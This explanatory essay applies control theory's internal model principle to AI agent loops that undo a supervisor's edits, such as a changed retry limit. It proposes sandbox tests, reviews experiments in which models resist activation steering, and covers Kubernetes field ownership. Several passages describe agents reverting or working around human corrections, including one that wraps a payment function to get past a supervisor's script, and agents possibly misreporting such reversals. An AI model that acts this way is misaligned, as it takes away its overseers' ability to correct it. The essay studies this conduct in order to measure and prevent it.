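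Suppose the agent stores seven numbers, one for each day of the week, but the supervisor's rule applies every eighth day. The rule falls on a different weekday each time, so the stored numbers never match it. About 19.9 of the 20 lines survive, and the report a week after each cut is about 10 lines too long. A constant rule has no period, so an agent that only has to cancel a constant rule can't make this mistake.

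The usual remedy is to let the controller estimate its own settings as it runs. Sepulchre and colleagues argue that this kind of adaptation has historically made controllers less robust. For example, an agent that infers the supervisor's schedule from a few weeks of logs might treat a public holiday as a new pattern and request the wrong length for weeks afterwards.

### How bacteria cancel a constant signal

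The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims toward higher concentrations of certain chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis. When the concentration rises and stays at its new level, the activity of the cell's receptors changes at first and then returns to its earlier value, which biologists call *adaptation*. Adaptation is perfect if the activity returns exactly. Briat and Khammash (2022), in *Noise in Biomolecular Systems*, equate perfect adaptation with zero steady-state error under a constant disturbance.

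In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) attributed this to integral action. In the model they analysed, one enzyme attaches chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors at a steady rate, and another removes them only from active receptors. The number of tags therefore stops changing only at one level of receptor activity, whatever the outside concentration. That number is the accumulator, much like the heater's stored total.

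Part of the evidence is theoretical and experimental work by Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler, which Yi and colleagues cite. In that work, adaptation stayed precise despite large changes in protein amounts and reaction speeds. If this precision depended on a delicate balance between fixed quantities, those changes should have disrupted it. The experiments thus give some support for the robustness that Francis and Wonham's theorem assumes.

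Full robustness in their sense is harder to establish. Sontag points out that the cell would have to adapt perfectly even if the outside chemical acted directly on the signals to its motors in arbitrary ways, which is hard to check experimentally. His theorem instead requires *signal detection*, meaning that the output must react to sudden changes in the input. Some condition of this kind is necessary because a system whose output is always zero cancels every disturbance without containing a model of any of them.

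Sontag's theorem also applies to nonlinear systems, under further technical conditions, and doesn't require dividing the system into a plant and a controller. If such a system cancels every signal that a given exosystem can produce, it contains a part that can generate those signals and whose only input is the error. The exosystem must keep returning close to its earlier states, which allows constant and oscillating signals but excludes ramps. Sontag's separate argument for linear systems also covers ramps. In his chemotaxis example, the total of bound and unbound receptors is the integrator.

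In an AI loop, the nearest equivalent of signal detection is a new edit making the check fail at first. If the check then passes again while the edit is still in force, we should expect, by analogy with Sontag's theorem, to find a stored correction. His equations don't describe language models, so the analogy is only a reason to look for one.

*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in biology, and that cells may manage well enough with something close to it. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* notes that some systems adapt by other mechanisms, such as a feed-forward loop in which a signal triggers a response and also suppresses it by another route. Good cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of integral action than exact cancellation that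 persists when conditions change.

### Where the principle no longer applies

The internal model principle does not apply if the cancellation is only approximate. Suppose the payment test accepts any retry limit from 4 to 6, and the script may change the limit by anything from −2 to +2. An agent with a one-bit memory can make the test pass under all five edits by writing 6 when the edit is −2, −1 or 0, and 4 when it is +1 or +2. The final limit is then never more than one retry away from 5, even though the agent has far too little memory to cancel all five edits exactly. The theorem is therefore little help to a supervisor who needs her whole edit to last, because it only limits which agents can cancel the edit exactly.

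Random variation is also a problem, because a language model asked for 120 lines might write 117 one day and 124 the next. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) that a controller that has to stay within a margin despite noise must keep reacting to the noise, even while the result is acceptable. Such a controller breaks the rule in step 4 of Wonham's version, and most AI loops probably do too. The three-edit example is therefore best read as an idealised case that shows why memory is needed, not as a proof about a particular coding agent.

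Nonlinear plants limit what any controller can achieve. In *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021) consider a sinusoidal disturbance that passes through an unknown nonlinear distortion before it reaches the plant. The distortion adds new frequencies, but the controller's oscillator matches only the original one. They prove that for some problems, no smooth controller with a finite number of state variables can guarantee zero error under every small distortion. They conclude that robust designs should aim for approximate cancellation in such cases.

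This result is less reassuring for constant edits. A constant that passes through a fixed distortion is still a constant, so an integrator can cancel it exactly if the loop settles. In an AI loop, then, a rule that never changes is the edit most exposed to exact cancellation, while an edit that varies in a complicated pattern is more likely to leave some effect.

The theory also has little to offer for loops that only have to get certain events right, which Sepulchre and colleagues call *event regulation*. They illustrate it with a 1995 experiment in which researchers stimulated the same nerve cell 25 times. Under a constant current, the timing of the cell's spikes drifted apart from trial to trial. When the researchers repeated the same irregular current, the spikes lined up closely. The cell could produce reliable events under variable conditions, but Sepulchre and colleagues say that no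 theory of event regulation exists yet.

A coding agent may be in a similar position, because its tests might have to pass only when somebody merges the code, and the files can be in any state before that. Wonham's version covers systems that move in steps, but it requires the result to stay good at every step once the loop has settled. So we can't use it to work out how much memory an agent needs if the agent only has to restore the retry limit just before each merge.

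### What alignment researchers have tried to infer

Some alignment researchers hoped the internal model principle could supply a *selection theorem*. In *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they work, this is a result that derives a system's internal structure from its behaviour. If a theorem showed that any system that effectively steers the world must contain a model of it, researchers would know one thing to expect inside a powerful AI. In *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, Harwood accepts the principle's proof but concludes that the principle is not very helpful for this purpose.

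Several of his objections concern what the theorem leaves out. It describes the controller only while things are going well, but an effective agent also has to understand bad situations to get out of them. It also assumes a world without randomness. And it doesn't require the controller to do anything, because the rule that moves the whole system from state to state could leave the controller with no influence on its surroundings.

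Harwood's example is two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Each clock's state matches the other's at every moment, so each counts as a model of the other. But if someone moves the hands of the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock doesn't change. Harwood argues that a genuine world model should respond when the world changes.

He also retells an example from Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. A wave either throws a radioactive rock high up a beach or drags it to the seabed, and the rock stays where it lands. High and low waves then alternate every hour. The rock's decay shows how many hours have passed, and its position shows whether the first wave was high. Together these give the height of the current wave, so the rock meets the definition of a model of the waves although it controls nothing. Thobani concludes that the definition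 is too permissive, and that a genuine model has to make predictions that represent things in the world.

Wonham's 2018 version partly answers the clock example, because it requires the system to reach good states from any starting point. Two unconnected clocks that start an hour apart will stay an hour apart, so they fail the requirement. The agent in the three-edit example meets it. If the supervisor changes her script from −1 to +1, the payment test fails and the agent's memory moves to the new correction. But the requirement is easy to evade by describing the clocks in a way that leaves out every state in which they disagree.

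A commenter on Harwood's earlier explanation, *The Internal Model Principle*, asked whether the theorem assumes its conclusion. Harwood replied that this sounded about right. In his view, Wonham and his co-authors add the claim that working controllers satisfy the assumptions.

These objections weaken the use of the principle less here. The three-edit argument requires only that different edits need different actions while the test gives the same result. It doesn't depend on whether the stored correction counts as a world model or the loop counts as an agent.

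Baltieri and colleagues make the meaning of "model" more precise. Under weaker assumptions than Wonham's, they show that the controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and itself. Concluding that it models only the outside world requires assuming that each state of the outside world corresponds to exactly one state of the settled system, which they find hard to justify in practice. A coding agent could easily violate this assumption. If a script lowers the retry limit by one, the agent might write 6 as the limit, or it might leave the limit alone and add a retry elsewhere in the program. Its memory would then reflect which repair it had chosen as well as which edit the supervisor had made.

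They also connect the principle to *Bayesian filtering*, in which a system keeps beliefs about something hidden and updates them as evidence arrives. Whenever a controller has an internal model in the theorem's sense, an observer can consistently interpret it as a Bayesian filter. In the three-edit example, a stored correction of +1 can stand for the belief that the script subtracts 1.

This is a very simple filter. It represents which states of the world are possible but not how likely each one is, and new observations don't change its beliefs because the result only shows again that the check has passed. The interpretation also comes from the observer. An engineer could likewise describe the heater's stored total as a belief about an open window without changing how the heater behaves.

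## Test a loop by applying, holding and releasing an edit

Anyone who needs to know how much of an edit will survive in a particular language-model agent has to measure it. They can run the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of its files and tools with no access to live systems, then make edits of known size and record what happens to them. Psychologists have long used a similar method to work out what people are trying to do.

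### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers developed *perceptual control theory*, which holds that people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to a reference value. In *The Nature of Robots*, Powers (1979) described how to find out what a system is controlling. The tester chooses a variable and predicts how far a push would move it if nothing resisted. If the variable moves much less than that, the tester looks for whatever is pushing back and for the sensor that guides it, then blocks the sensor. If the push now has its full effect, the system was controlling the variable.

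Powers illustrated the idea with three cursors that drift across a screen. A person holds one of them still with a handle that moves all three. In a typical run, the handle's position had a correlation of 0.995 with the hidden disturbance to that cursor, but only about 0.1 with the cursor itself. An observer looking for the cause of the handle's movements would therefore dismiss the cursor, even though the person was controlling it.

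The status report can mislead in the same way. Someone who searched the logs for whatever varies with the agent's requests would find the supervisor's cut but miss the report's length, because integral action keeps it at 100 lines.

Watching the actions doesn't help much either. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a video of two pens pulling on a knotted rubber band. The person holding one pen had been told to keep the knot over a dot, which meant mirroring the other person's movements. None of the 102 viewers in the first study guessed this goal, and 13 percent of the 203 people in an online study did. Many thought the person was drawing something. Asking viewers to watch the knot made little difference, with 5 of 40 getting it right compared with 4 of 39 who watched the pen. A supervisor who reads an agent's commands may be no better at working out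 what the loop regulates.

Powers also described how his test can mislead. In his example, someone pushes a life-sized statue and it barely tilts. A hidden iron rod may be holding it up, with no control system involved, or motors may be tilting the base to keep it upright. The tester covers a nearby photocell, but this only turns on the floodlights. The motors rely on strain gauges in the base, and when the tester disconnects those, the statue tilts. An angry groundskeeper then arrives and may be a second control system.

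An AI loop can mislead a tester in three ways. An edit may have no effect because the program reads its settings from somewhere else. Hiding the test results may change nothing because the agent compares the files directly. A nightly repair job may undo an edit that the first agent left alone.

A resisted push shows that something is under control, but not whether the control is proportional or integral, because both kinds resist. *To Mix or Not To Mix?*, an article on evaluating psychological therapies, treats a disturbance that the subject leaves in place as evidence against the hypothesis. That rule would fail for a 4-line cut to the status report if the check tolerates a cut that small. A tester therefore needs to try edits of several sizes and watch what happens when each one ends.

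### A procedure for a sandboxed agent

1. Fix the model version, the harness and all settings, and start every run from the same saved copy of the files and notes. Keep the schedule of edits where the agent can't read it.
2. Run the agent without any edits to see how much the regulated variable changes by itself. Then make the edits with the agent switched off, to check that they have the expected effect.
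3. Make a one-off edit and record whether it disappears, and how quickly.
4. From a fresh copy, apply a sustained edit and hold it until the variable settles. Repeat with several sizes, such as cuts of 5, 10, 20 and 40 lines.
5. Release each edit without telling the agent, and keep recording until the variable settles again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with an edit that grows every cycle and with one that follows a schedule, such as Mondays only.

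The harness has to stay the same throughout, because the result applies only to the combination of model and harness that the tester ran.

The agent also needs the same access in the test as in real use. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* quotes advice that an experimenter should establish what the subject can perceive, how it can act and what is disturbing it. If an edit survives because the sandboxed agent has no permission to change the file, we learn nothing about whether an agent with permission would undo it.

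The hold should last longer than the loop's slowest response. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* defines *control lag* as the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and a correction reaching the model. The hold should also cover at least one conversation summary, one change of plan and one scheduled job, if the loop has them. The agent with a three-entry memory, for example, seemed to cancel the whole edit until the fifth day.

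Testers should record exactly how they made each edit. For the status report, a rule that removes 20 lines is a different test from one that keeps only the first 80. *From Biological Mechanisms to Task-Oriented Design Principles*, a review of fish-like robots, similarly notes that a jet of water and a shifted payload test different mechanisms. The edits should also separate the variables that the loop might be regulating. If the agent might be counting words instead of lines, the tester can join pairs of lines, which changes the line count but not the word count.

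To release an edit, the tester may have to restore the original value as well as stop reapplying the edit. If a script has been resetting the payment program's retry limit from five to one, the limit stays at one when the script stops, because the file keeps the last value. Suppose that during the hold, the agent got around the script by writing a second function that calls the payment function five times. Once the limit is back at five, each of those calls can retry five times, so a failed charge could be retried 25 times.

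### What to log

The tester should measure the regulated variable from outside the loop, by counting the lines in the published report instead of trusting the agent's own count. She should also record every action, including the number of lines the agent requests.

To catch any accumulator, the log should include every version of the files the agent writes and rereads, every conversation summary, and the full text the harness sends to the model at each step.

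The tester can then check whether a note matters. Suppose the report is back at 100 lines with the 20-line rule in force, and the agent's notes say that it last requested 120. She changes only that figure, to 100. If the next report has 80 lines, the agent's correction was stored in the note. The review of fish-like robots recommends a similar check for adaptive controllers, freezing the variable that adapts to see what changes.

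An agent's stated reasons are worth saving, but they are weak evidence of what caused its action. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate their confidence in their own reasoning. The average rating was 4.55 out of 5 when the reasoning was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity distinguished wrong reasoning from right with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that read only the text scored 0.59. The experiment didn't test reasons for undoing an edit, but it shows that a model's written account can leave out information found in its internal activity. If an agent writes that it restored five retries because a test failed, the tester should treat that explanation as a hypothesis and check it by removing the test.

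### Reading the results

This table gives the calculated results for seven versions of the status-report agent. The middle columns show how many lines are missing once the loop has settled under each rule.

| Agent | Rule removes 5 | Removes 10 | Removes 20 | Removes 40 | First report after releasing the 20-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always requests 100 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 lines |
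| Requests 100 plus half the last error | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 106.7 lines |
| Adds half the error to its last request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 lines |
| Same, but can't request more than 110 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 110 lines |
| Same, but accepts any report within 5 lines | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 115 lines |
| Same, but loses a tenth of its extra lines each day | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 116.7 lines |
| Always requests 120 | 15 too many | 10 too many | 0 | 20 | 120 lines |

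If the loop has integral action, it should completely cancel an edit of any size within the action's limits, and releasing the edit should cause an overshoot as large as the edit. The report jumps to 120 lines because the agent is still requesting 20 extra when the rule ends. It then falls to 110, 105 and 102.5 as the errors change sign.

Overshoot alone doesn't show integral action, because the agent with only proportional action also overshoots, to 106.7 lines. In every row, the overshoot equals the part of the edit that the agent was cancelling, so the missing lines and the overshoot add up to 20. If they don't in a real test, something else changed at the release. For example, the agent may have read that the rule had ended.

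Testing only one size of edit can also mislead. Under the 20-line rule, an agent that always requests 120 lines gives the same settled length and the same first report after release as an agent with integral action. A tester who also tries the 10-line rule can tell them apart.

In the persistent file, the overshoot can be larger than the edit. If the agent keeps a running total, the file reaches about 129 lines on the third day after the daily deletions stop, because the total takes time to come down. Without a running total, the file climbs back to 100 lines and doesn't overshoot.

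| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| A one-off edit disappears | The loop restores the variable or something replaced the file, with or without an accumulator |
| A one-off edit stays | The loop doesn't regulate that variable, tolerates an edit of that size or never measured it |
| The same share of a sustained edit survives at every size | The loop responds to present error, or its accumulator leaks |
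| The error fades to zero at every size, and release causes a temporary overshoot as large as the edit | Integral action |
| There is no error even on the first cycle, and no overshoot on release | The agent reads the rule and allows for it in advance |
| Nothing survives up to a certain size, and beyond that every extra line survives | The action has reached its limit |
| The edit holds for several cycles, then suddenly has no effect | The agent has probably changed its plan |
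| A steadily growing edit leaves a constant error | The loop has one running total |
| A steadily growing edit leaves a growing error | The loop has no running total, or a leaking one |
| A Monday-only rule ends, and the next Monday's report is 20 lines too long | The loop has stored the weekly pattern |

Varying the length of the hold can reveal windup. Suppose the agent can't request more than 110 lines but keeps adding half the error to a stored figure. Under the 20-line rule, the report stays 10 lines short, so the figure rises by 5 a day. After ten days at the limit, the figure is 50 lines above it. When the rule ends, the report is 10 lines too long and the figure falls by 5 a day, so the report stays at 110 lines for about ten days. Without windup, the overshoot's duration doesn't depend on how long the edit was held at the limit.

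### Rival explanations for a reverted edit

Suppose the supervisor changes the retry limit from five to one, and the limit later returns to five. The old test failed, so the agent may have been correcting that failure. A tester can check this by removing the test and repeating the run. Rewriting the test to accept both values would be less informative, because the agent might read the new test as permission for one retry.

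If the limit stays at one without the test, the failed check was probably the cause. If it still goes back to five, there are other explanations to separate:

| Explanation | Control run | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never saw the edit and wrote the line from an earlier reading | Make the harness reread the file just before each write | The limit stays at one |
| The agent or harness regenerated the file from an old copy | Also add a harmless comment elsewhere in the file | The comment disappears too |
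| The agent judged the edit mistaken | Put a reason for the new limit beside it | The agent restores five less often |
| Somebody told the agent to restore it | Remove the instruction from the goal, settings and notes | The limit stays at one |

The explanation may differ between runs. An agent might regenerate the file from an old copy in some runs and decide in others that one retry is too few. Logs of what the agent read before each write help to tell these cases apart.

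The harness may also be undoing the edit on its own. To check, the tester can replace the model with a dummy that returns the same harmless reply every time. If the limit still goes back to five, the model wasn't needed to restore it. The tester also needs to compare the result with the baseline, because an agent may occasionally rewrite this line even when nobody has touched it.

### When the same change comes from a fault

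To find out whether it matters that a person made the edit, the tester can make the same change at the same point in the agent's work and vary only the recorded source. The version history lists the supervisor as the source in some runs, a faulty update script in others, and no source in the rest. The tester should confirm from the logs that the agent read the history, since otherwise the runs would not differ for the agent.

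Similar reversal rates in all three groups would support the disturbance explanation. A lower rate for the supervisor's edits would suggest that the agent treats a person's involvement as a reason to keep a change. We would want this difference, because the agent has a good reason to repair a setting that a faulty script changed.

If the rate is higher for the supervisor's edits, the agent might have a motive to resist correction, but it might also have learned that this supervisor's earlier edits broke things. The tester should also compare the agent's final reports to see whether it mentions restoring a setting after a fault changed it but not after a person changed it.

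### How many runs are enough

Du and Chan point out that the same prompt can give different outputs, so one run says little about what an agent usually does. Suppose an agent leaves the retry limit alone in all of 20 independent runs. If the true rate of reversal were 14 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. The result therefore rules out rates above about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, but no lower ones. For *n* runs without a reversal, the upper limit is:

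*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

It takes 59 clean runs to get the limit below 5 percent and 299 to get it below 1 percent. A low rate can still matter in a loop that runs often. An agent with a 14 percent chance of undoing the edit each night would undo it within a week about two times in three.

Comparing how the agent responds to human edits and to faults takes more runs. If the agent reverses the supervisor's edit in 12 of 20 runs and the fault in 8 of 20, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. A tester needs about 100 runs of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between reversal rates of 60 and 40 percent.

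Suppose the status report's settled length varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 lines. The average of 20 runs is accurate to within about 2 lines. This is enough to tell integral action from an agent that leaves 3.3 lines of the edit, but not from one that leaves 0.4. The 20 figures should come from separate runs, because each day's length affects the next day's request.

The average can also hide rare but large errors, which Du and Chan allow for in their model of a language model's mistakes. For example, nineteen reports of 100 lines and one of 20 lines average 96 lines, but a supervisor would want to know about the short one.

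### Experiments that disturb a model's reasoning

Researchers have started to apply disturbances to language models and measure how well they recover. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took reasoning that had led to correct answers, changed it at one of five points and let the same model continue. Their seven kinds of change included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. They sampled eight continuations for each change, nearly three million in all.

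The models recovered almost completely in most cases. Von Recum and colleagues counted a recovery if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer, so up to three could fail. They also used only problems that every model had already solved, which probably made recovery easier.

To recover from a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9 to 32 percent more reasoning than in the original. The ninth wrote almost five times as much, but it also did so after harmless changes. The Wikipedia passage lengthened every model's reasoning by at least 53 percent. Models also expressed doubt more often just after most changes, then returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

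An inserted error is a one-off edit, so these results can't show whether anything accumulates. Even a controller with integral action returns to its usual output after a brief disturbance ends. Von Recum and colleagues came closer to a sustained edit by inserting up to five wrong steps, with the model's own reasoning in between. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent accuracy, but a correct final answer doesn't show whether the model responded more strongly to the fifth error than to the first.

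A model could also reach the right answer by ignoring the altered reasoning and solving the problem again. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this possibility by hiding the original question in one version of its experiment, so the model has only the faulty reasoning to work from. In another version, the reasoning ends immediately after the error, so the model can't correct it before answering. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) instead lets the model continue reasoning after an inserted thought and compares its performance with and without the insertion. All of these designs measure recovery from a single disturbance.

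### Steering that stays on during an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, kept a disturbance on for a whole answer. They used *activation steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding to its internal activity while it runs. They asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them toward an unrelated concept at every word fragment. In one example, the question was about probability and the steering was toward body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then started again with a mostly relevant explanation.

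The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 answers. It restarted and improved in 3.8 percent of all answers, while the four smaller models did both in less than 1 percent. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering clearly caused them. The measure misses answers that drift back to the question without an explicit restart.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested ten strengths of steering, with about 226 answers at each. Successful restarts were most common at a medium strength, where the rate was only 1 percent. Weak steering rarely caused a noticeable error, and strong steering made the text incoherent. Integral action would have removed the effect of steering at every strength within the model's limits. The corrected answers also kept traces of the steering. In one, the second explanation of probability scored 75 out of 100 and included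 a stray reference to optics. This looks more like partial recovery than integral action, although the rate of restarts doesn't directly measure how much steering remained.

To test what triggers a restart, the researchers also copied the start of a steered answer into a fresh run without steering. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases and improved in about 95 percent of those. Under continued steering, it restarted in 2 to 3 percent of cases and improved in about 50 percent of those. Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart. Such a restart is a response to present error and needs no accumulator.

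The results after a restart are harder to explain. In 447 cases, McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of the model's text while the steering stayed on. The text scored 8.7 with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 when it continued from ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model had corrected itself. Something that came with the correction helped the model resist the steering. It might be a stored correction that works against the steering, or the model's corrective wording might be a better reminder of the question than ordinary on-topic text.

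Prompt wording also affects these results. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent. A harness that keeps reminding an agent of its goal might similarly make the agent more likely to undo a human edit, although this experiment didn't involve agents or files. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that the model can't distinguish harmful steering from steering that people apply for safety, so it may resist both.

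None of these experiments separates accumulation from simple recovery. For activation steering, a release test could distinguish them. After the model has corrected itself, the tester would switch the steering off and let the answer continue. The question should call for the steered concept, such as asking how to teach a yoga class while steering toward body positions. If the model has built up a correction against the steering, it should then mention body positions less often than an unsteered model. The tester would also have to compare it with an unsteered model given the same corrective text, because the text alone might discourage mentions of body positions.

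## Change the loop so that a correction lasts

A person can protect almost any edit by switching the loop off, but then the loop also stops repairing faults. Usually she wants it to keep her edit and still repair faults. Whether a controller can do both depends on what it can observe.

### Why an edit and a matching fault get the same response

*PID Control* gives the settled result of a loop with proportional action in one equation. If we split the disturbance into a human edit *h* and a fault *f* that enter at the same point, the equation becomes:

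*x = [KG(r − n) + G(b + h + f)] / (1 + KG)*

In this equation *x* is the result, *r* the target, *n* the measurement error, *b* the controller's output when the error is zero, *K* the strength of its response and *G* the plant's gain.

The edit *h* and the fault *f* affect the output only through their sum. The status-report agent requests 100 lines plus half the last error, so *r* and *b* are both 100, *K* is one half and *G* is 1. The report's length is therefore 100 + (*h* + *f*)/1.5. A supervisor's rule that removes 20 lines leaves a report of 86.7 lines, and so does a bug that drops the last 20 lines of every draft. Changing *K* would change both results by the same amount.

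Adding an accumulator or a more capable model doesn't help the agent tell a correction from a fault. Suppose the supervisor changes the retry limit from five to one in one run, and a faulty script makes the same change in another. If everything the agent reads is identical in both runs, it takes the same first action, finds the same files on the next cycle, and continues to act the same way. A language model's choices vary at random, but the probabilities are the same in both runs. An agent that reliably kept the supervisor's change would therefore keep the script's change just as reliably.

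The loop can respond differently to a human correction than to a disturbance only if it can observe a difference between them. That difference could be a label, such as a record of who made the change, or an entry point that only people can use, such as the goal text. It could also be timing. For example, a team could agree that any change made during its morning review is deliberate.

Each of these fails when a fault can look the same. A faulty script may run under the supervisor's account, overwrite the goal text or run during the review. In the equation, *r* and *n* appear only as a difference, so a false reading has the same effect as a change of target. If a thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the room ends up as cool as if someone had turned the dial down by 3 degrees.

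### Comparing the possible changes

| Change to the loop | How it works | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the target | The loop works toward the new value | Somebody has to find every copy of the old target | The result returns to the old value |
| Stop regulating the variable | The controller no longer changes it | The loop no longer repairs faults in it | The setting stays, but the behaviour it controlled changes |
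| Widen the tolerance | The check passes with the edit in place | Faults of the same size also pass | The result settles at the edge of the tolerance, with part of the edit gone |
| Cap the accumulator | The correction can't grow past a limit | The loop can't fully repair large lasting faults | Small edits disappear completely |
| Make the accumulator leak | The stored correction fades | Part of every lasting fault remains | The edit's effect is much smaller than the leak was meant to leave |
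| Reset the accumulator | The loop loses the correction it has built up | It has to start again on lasting faults | The edit works after each reset, then fades |
| Let the target drift | The loop gradually accepts a change | It accepts damage too | The target moves although nobody has made an edit |

Only the first change makes the loop restore the edited value when something else disturbs it. In the status report, suppose the agent adjusts each request from the last one and already asks for 120 lines to offset the supervisor's rule, which cuts 20. If she changes the target to 80, the request falls to 100 and the rule cuts the report to 80. If she then drops the rule, the next report has 100 lines, but the accumulator that offset her rule brings the following ones to 90, 85 and so on down to 80.

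The second change can separate edits from faults if it applies only to settings that a person has claimed. The other five have the same effect on an edit and a fault of the same size and duration, so they can keep the edit only by leaving the fault unrepaired. For example, to keep the whole 20-line cut by widening the tolerance, the supervisor has to accept any report of 80 lines or more, including one that lost its last 20 lines to a bug. Capping the request at 105 lines keeps 15 lines of the cut her rule makes, but would also leave 15 of the lines lost to the bug missing.

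These changes can still be reasonable when faults are rare or harmless. A team that cares little about the exact length of its reports loses almost nothing by widening the tolerance. But the same approach would be a poor way to protect a payment setting, where a small fault can cause double billing.

### How Kubernetes records who manages a setting

Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes how the server-management software labels each field of a configuration with a *field manager*, meaning the person or program that relies on the field's value.

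Suppose a deployment tool sets the number of web-server copies to five, and an engineer later changes it to three. Kubernetes now records her as the manager of that field. When the tool next tries to apply its configuration with the value five, Kubernetes rejects the request and reports a conflict. The tool can then force its own value through and take over the field, leave the field out of its configuration, or adopt the engineer's value and become a joint manager.

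The engineer can also claim a value before anybody changes it. If she applies a configuration containing the current number, she becomes a joint manager of that value, and a later apply request with a different number produces a conflict. Otherwise, a tool could overwrite her setting with no sign that somebody else depended on it.

Strimzi (2026), a project for running the Kafka messaging system on Kubernetes, adopted field management after other software modified configurations that its controller maintained. The controller restored them, and the two programs could keep reversing each other's changes. With field management, the controller can write only the fields it manages.

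The protection depends on how the controller uses it. A program that sends an ordinary update replaces the value without triggering a conflict. Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers overwrite conflicting values on objects they own and manage, because a controller may have no way to resolve a conflict. An engineer's change to such a field would be lost. By contrast, according to a post by Kubernetes (2022), the deployment tool Kluctl leaves alone any field it no longer manages unless a user tells it to overwrite the field.

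The label can also be too vague to distinguish a correction from a fault. When kubectl, the standard command-line tool, applies a configuration, it gives its own name as the manager by default. If the engineer and a faulty script both keep that default, Kubernetes records both as "kubectl".

Labels can also cover too much. Kubernetes treats some lists as a single unit with one manager, so an engineer who changes one entry takes over the whole list. A similar system for a coding agent would have to let engineers claim individual settings, because a claim on the whole payment file would stop the agent from repairing anything else in it.

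Handing over a field can leave a gap in which no one specifies its value. Suppose a user has set three copies and wants an automatic scaler to take over. If she removes the number from her configuration before the scaler writes its own, Kubernetes resets it to the default of one copy, which may be too few. The documentation advises her to leave the number in place until a conflict shows that the scaler has taken control, or to hold it under a temporary manager's name in the meantime. A supervisor who deletes the old payment test before adding a new one leaves the same kind of gap, in which nothing specifies the retry limit.

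A coding agent's harness could likewise record the supervisor as the manager of the retry limit and reject the agent's attempts to change it. If the old test still expects five retries, though, it will keep failing, and the agent will still have a reason to look for another way to make it pass. The harness should tell the agent why it rejected the change, and somebody should update the test. Otherwise the agent may keep accumulating failures that it has no permitted way to fix.

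### A target that drifts toward a persistent edit

A loop without labels could use time instead, and slowly accept any change that lasts. Suppose the supervisor deletes 20 lines, once, from the status report that persists as a single file of 100 lines. Each day, the agent compares the number of missing lines with the number it accepts as missing. It restores a share *K* of the difference and raises the accepted number by a share *a* of it.

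With *K* at one half and *a* at one tenth, the file changes like this:

| Day | Lines missing | Missing lines accepted | Difference | Lines restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Settled | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |

Each day, restoring lines and accepting their loss together reduce the difference by a share *K + a*. Over the whole process, the differences therefore add up to the original edit *d* divided by *K + a*. The agent accepts a share *a* of that total, so:

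*residual = d × a / (K + a)*

This holds as long as *K + a* is strictly between 0 and 2, so that the loop settles. If the target is fixed, *a* is zero and none of the edit survives, while half of it survives if *a* equals *K*. To keep 18 of the 20 lines deleted, *a* has to be nine times *K*, for example *a* = 0.45 and *K* = 0.05. With those values the agent restores only one line on the first day, so it also repairs real damage very slowly.

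A standing rule keeps the same fraction of its effect in the loop that writes a new report every day and adds to its last request. If that agent accepts a tenth of each difference and adds half of the difference to its request, the supervisor's 20-line rule leaves the report 3.3 lines short, instead of having no lasting effect.

The agent accepts damage in the same proportion. If a crash deletes 20 lines from the file, 3.3 of them never come back.

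Repeated damage is worse. Suppose a bug deletes one line a day. With a fixed target, the agent that restores half the gap finds the file 2 lines short at every count. With the drifting target, the agent accepts about one-sixth of a line more each day, so the file loses about 60 lines in a year. The difference that the agent measures stays at about 1.7 lines, so its own check doesn't detect the growing loss.

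A team that uses a drifting target should therefore keep a copy of the original target and compare the file with both. It could also limit the total drift to, say, 10 lines. That limit would stop the slow loss, but the loop would then undo at least half of a deliberate 20-line deletion. If the team can label the supervisor's deletions, it doesn't need drift, because the harness can change the target as soon as she makes one.

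### Windup when a person holds the result

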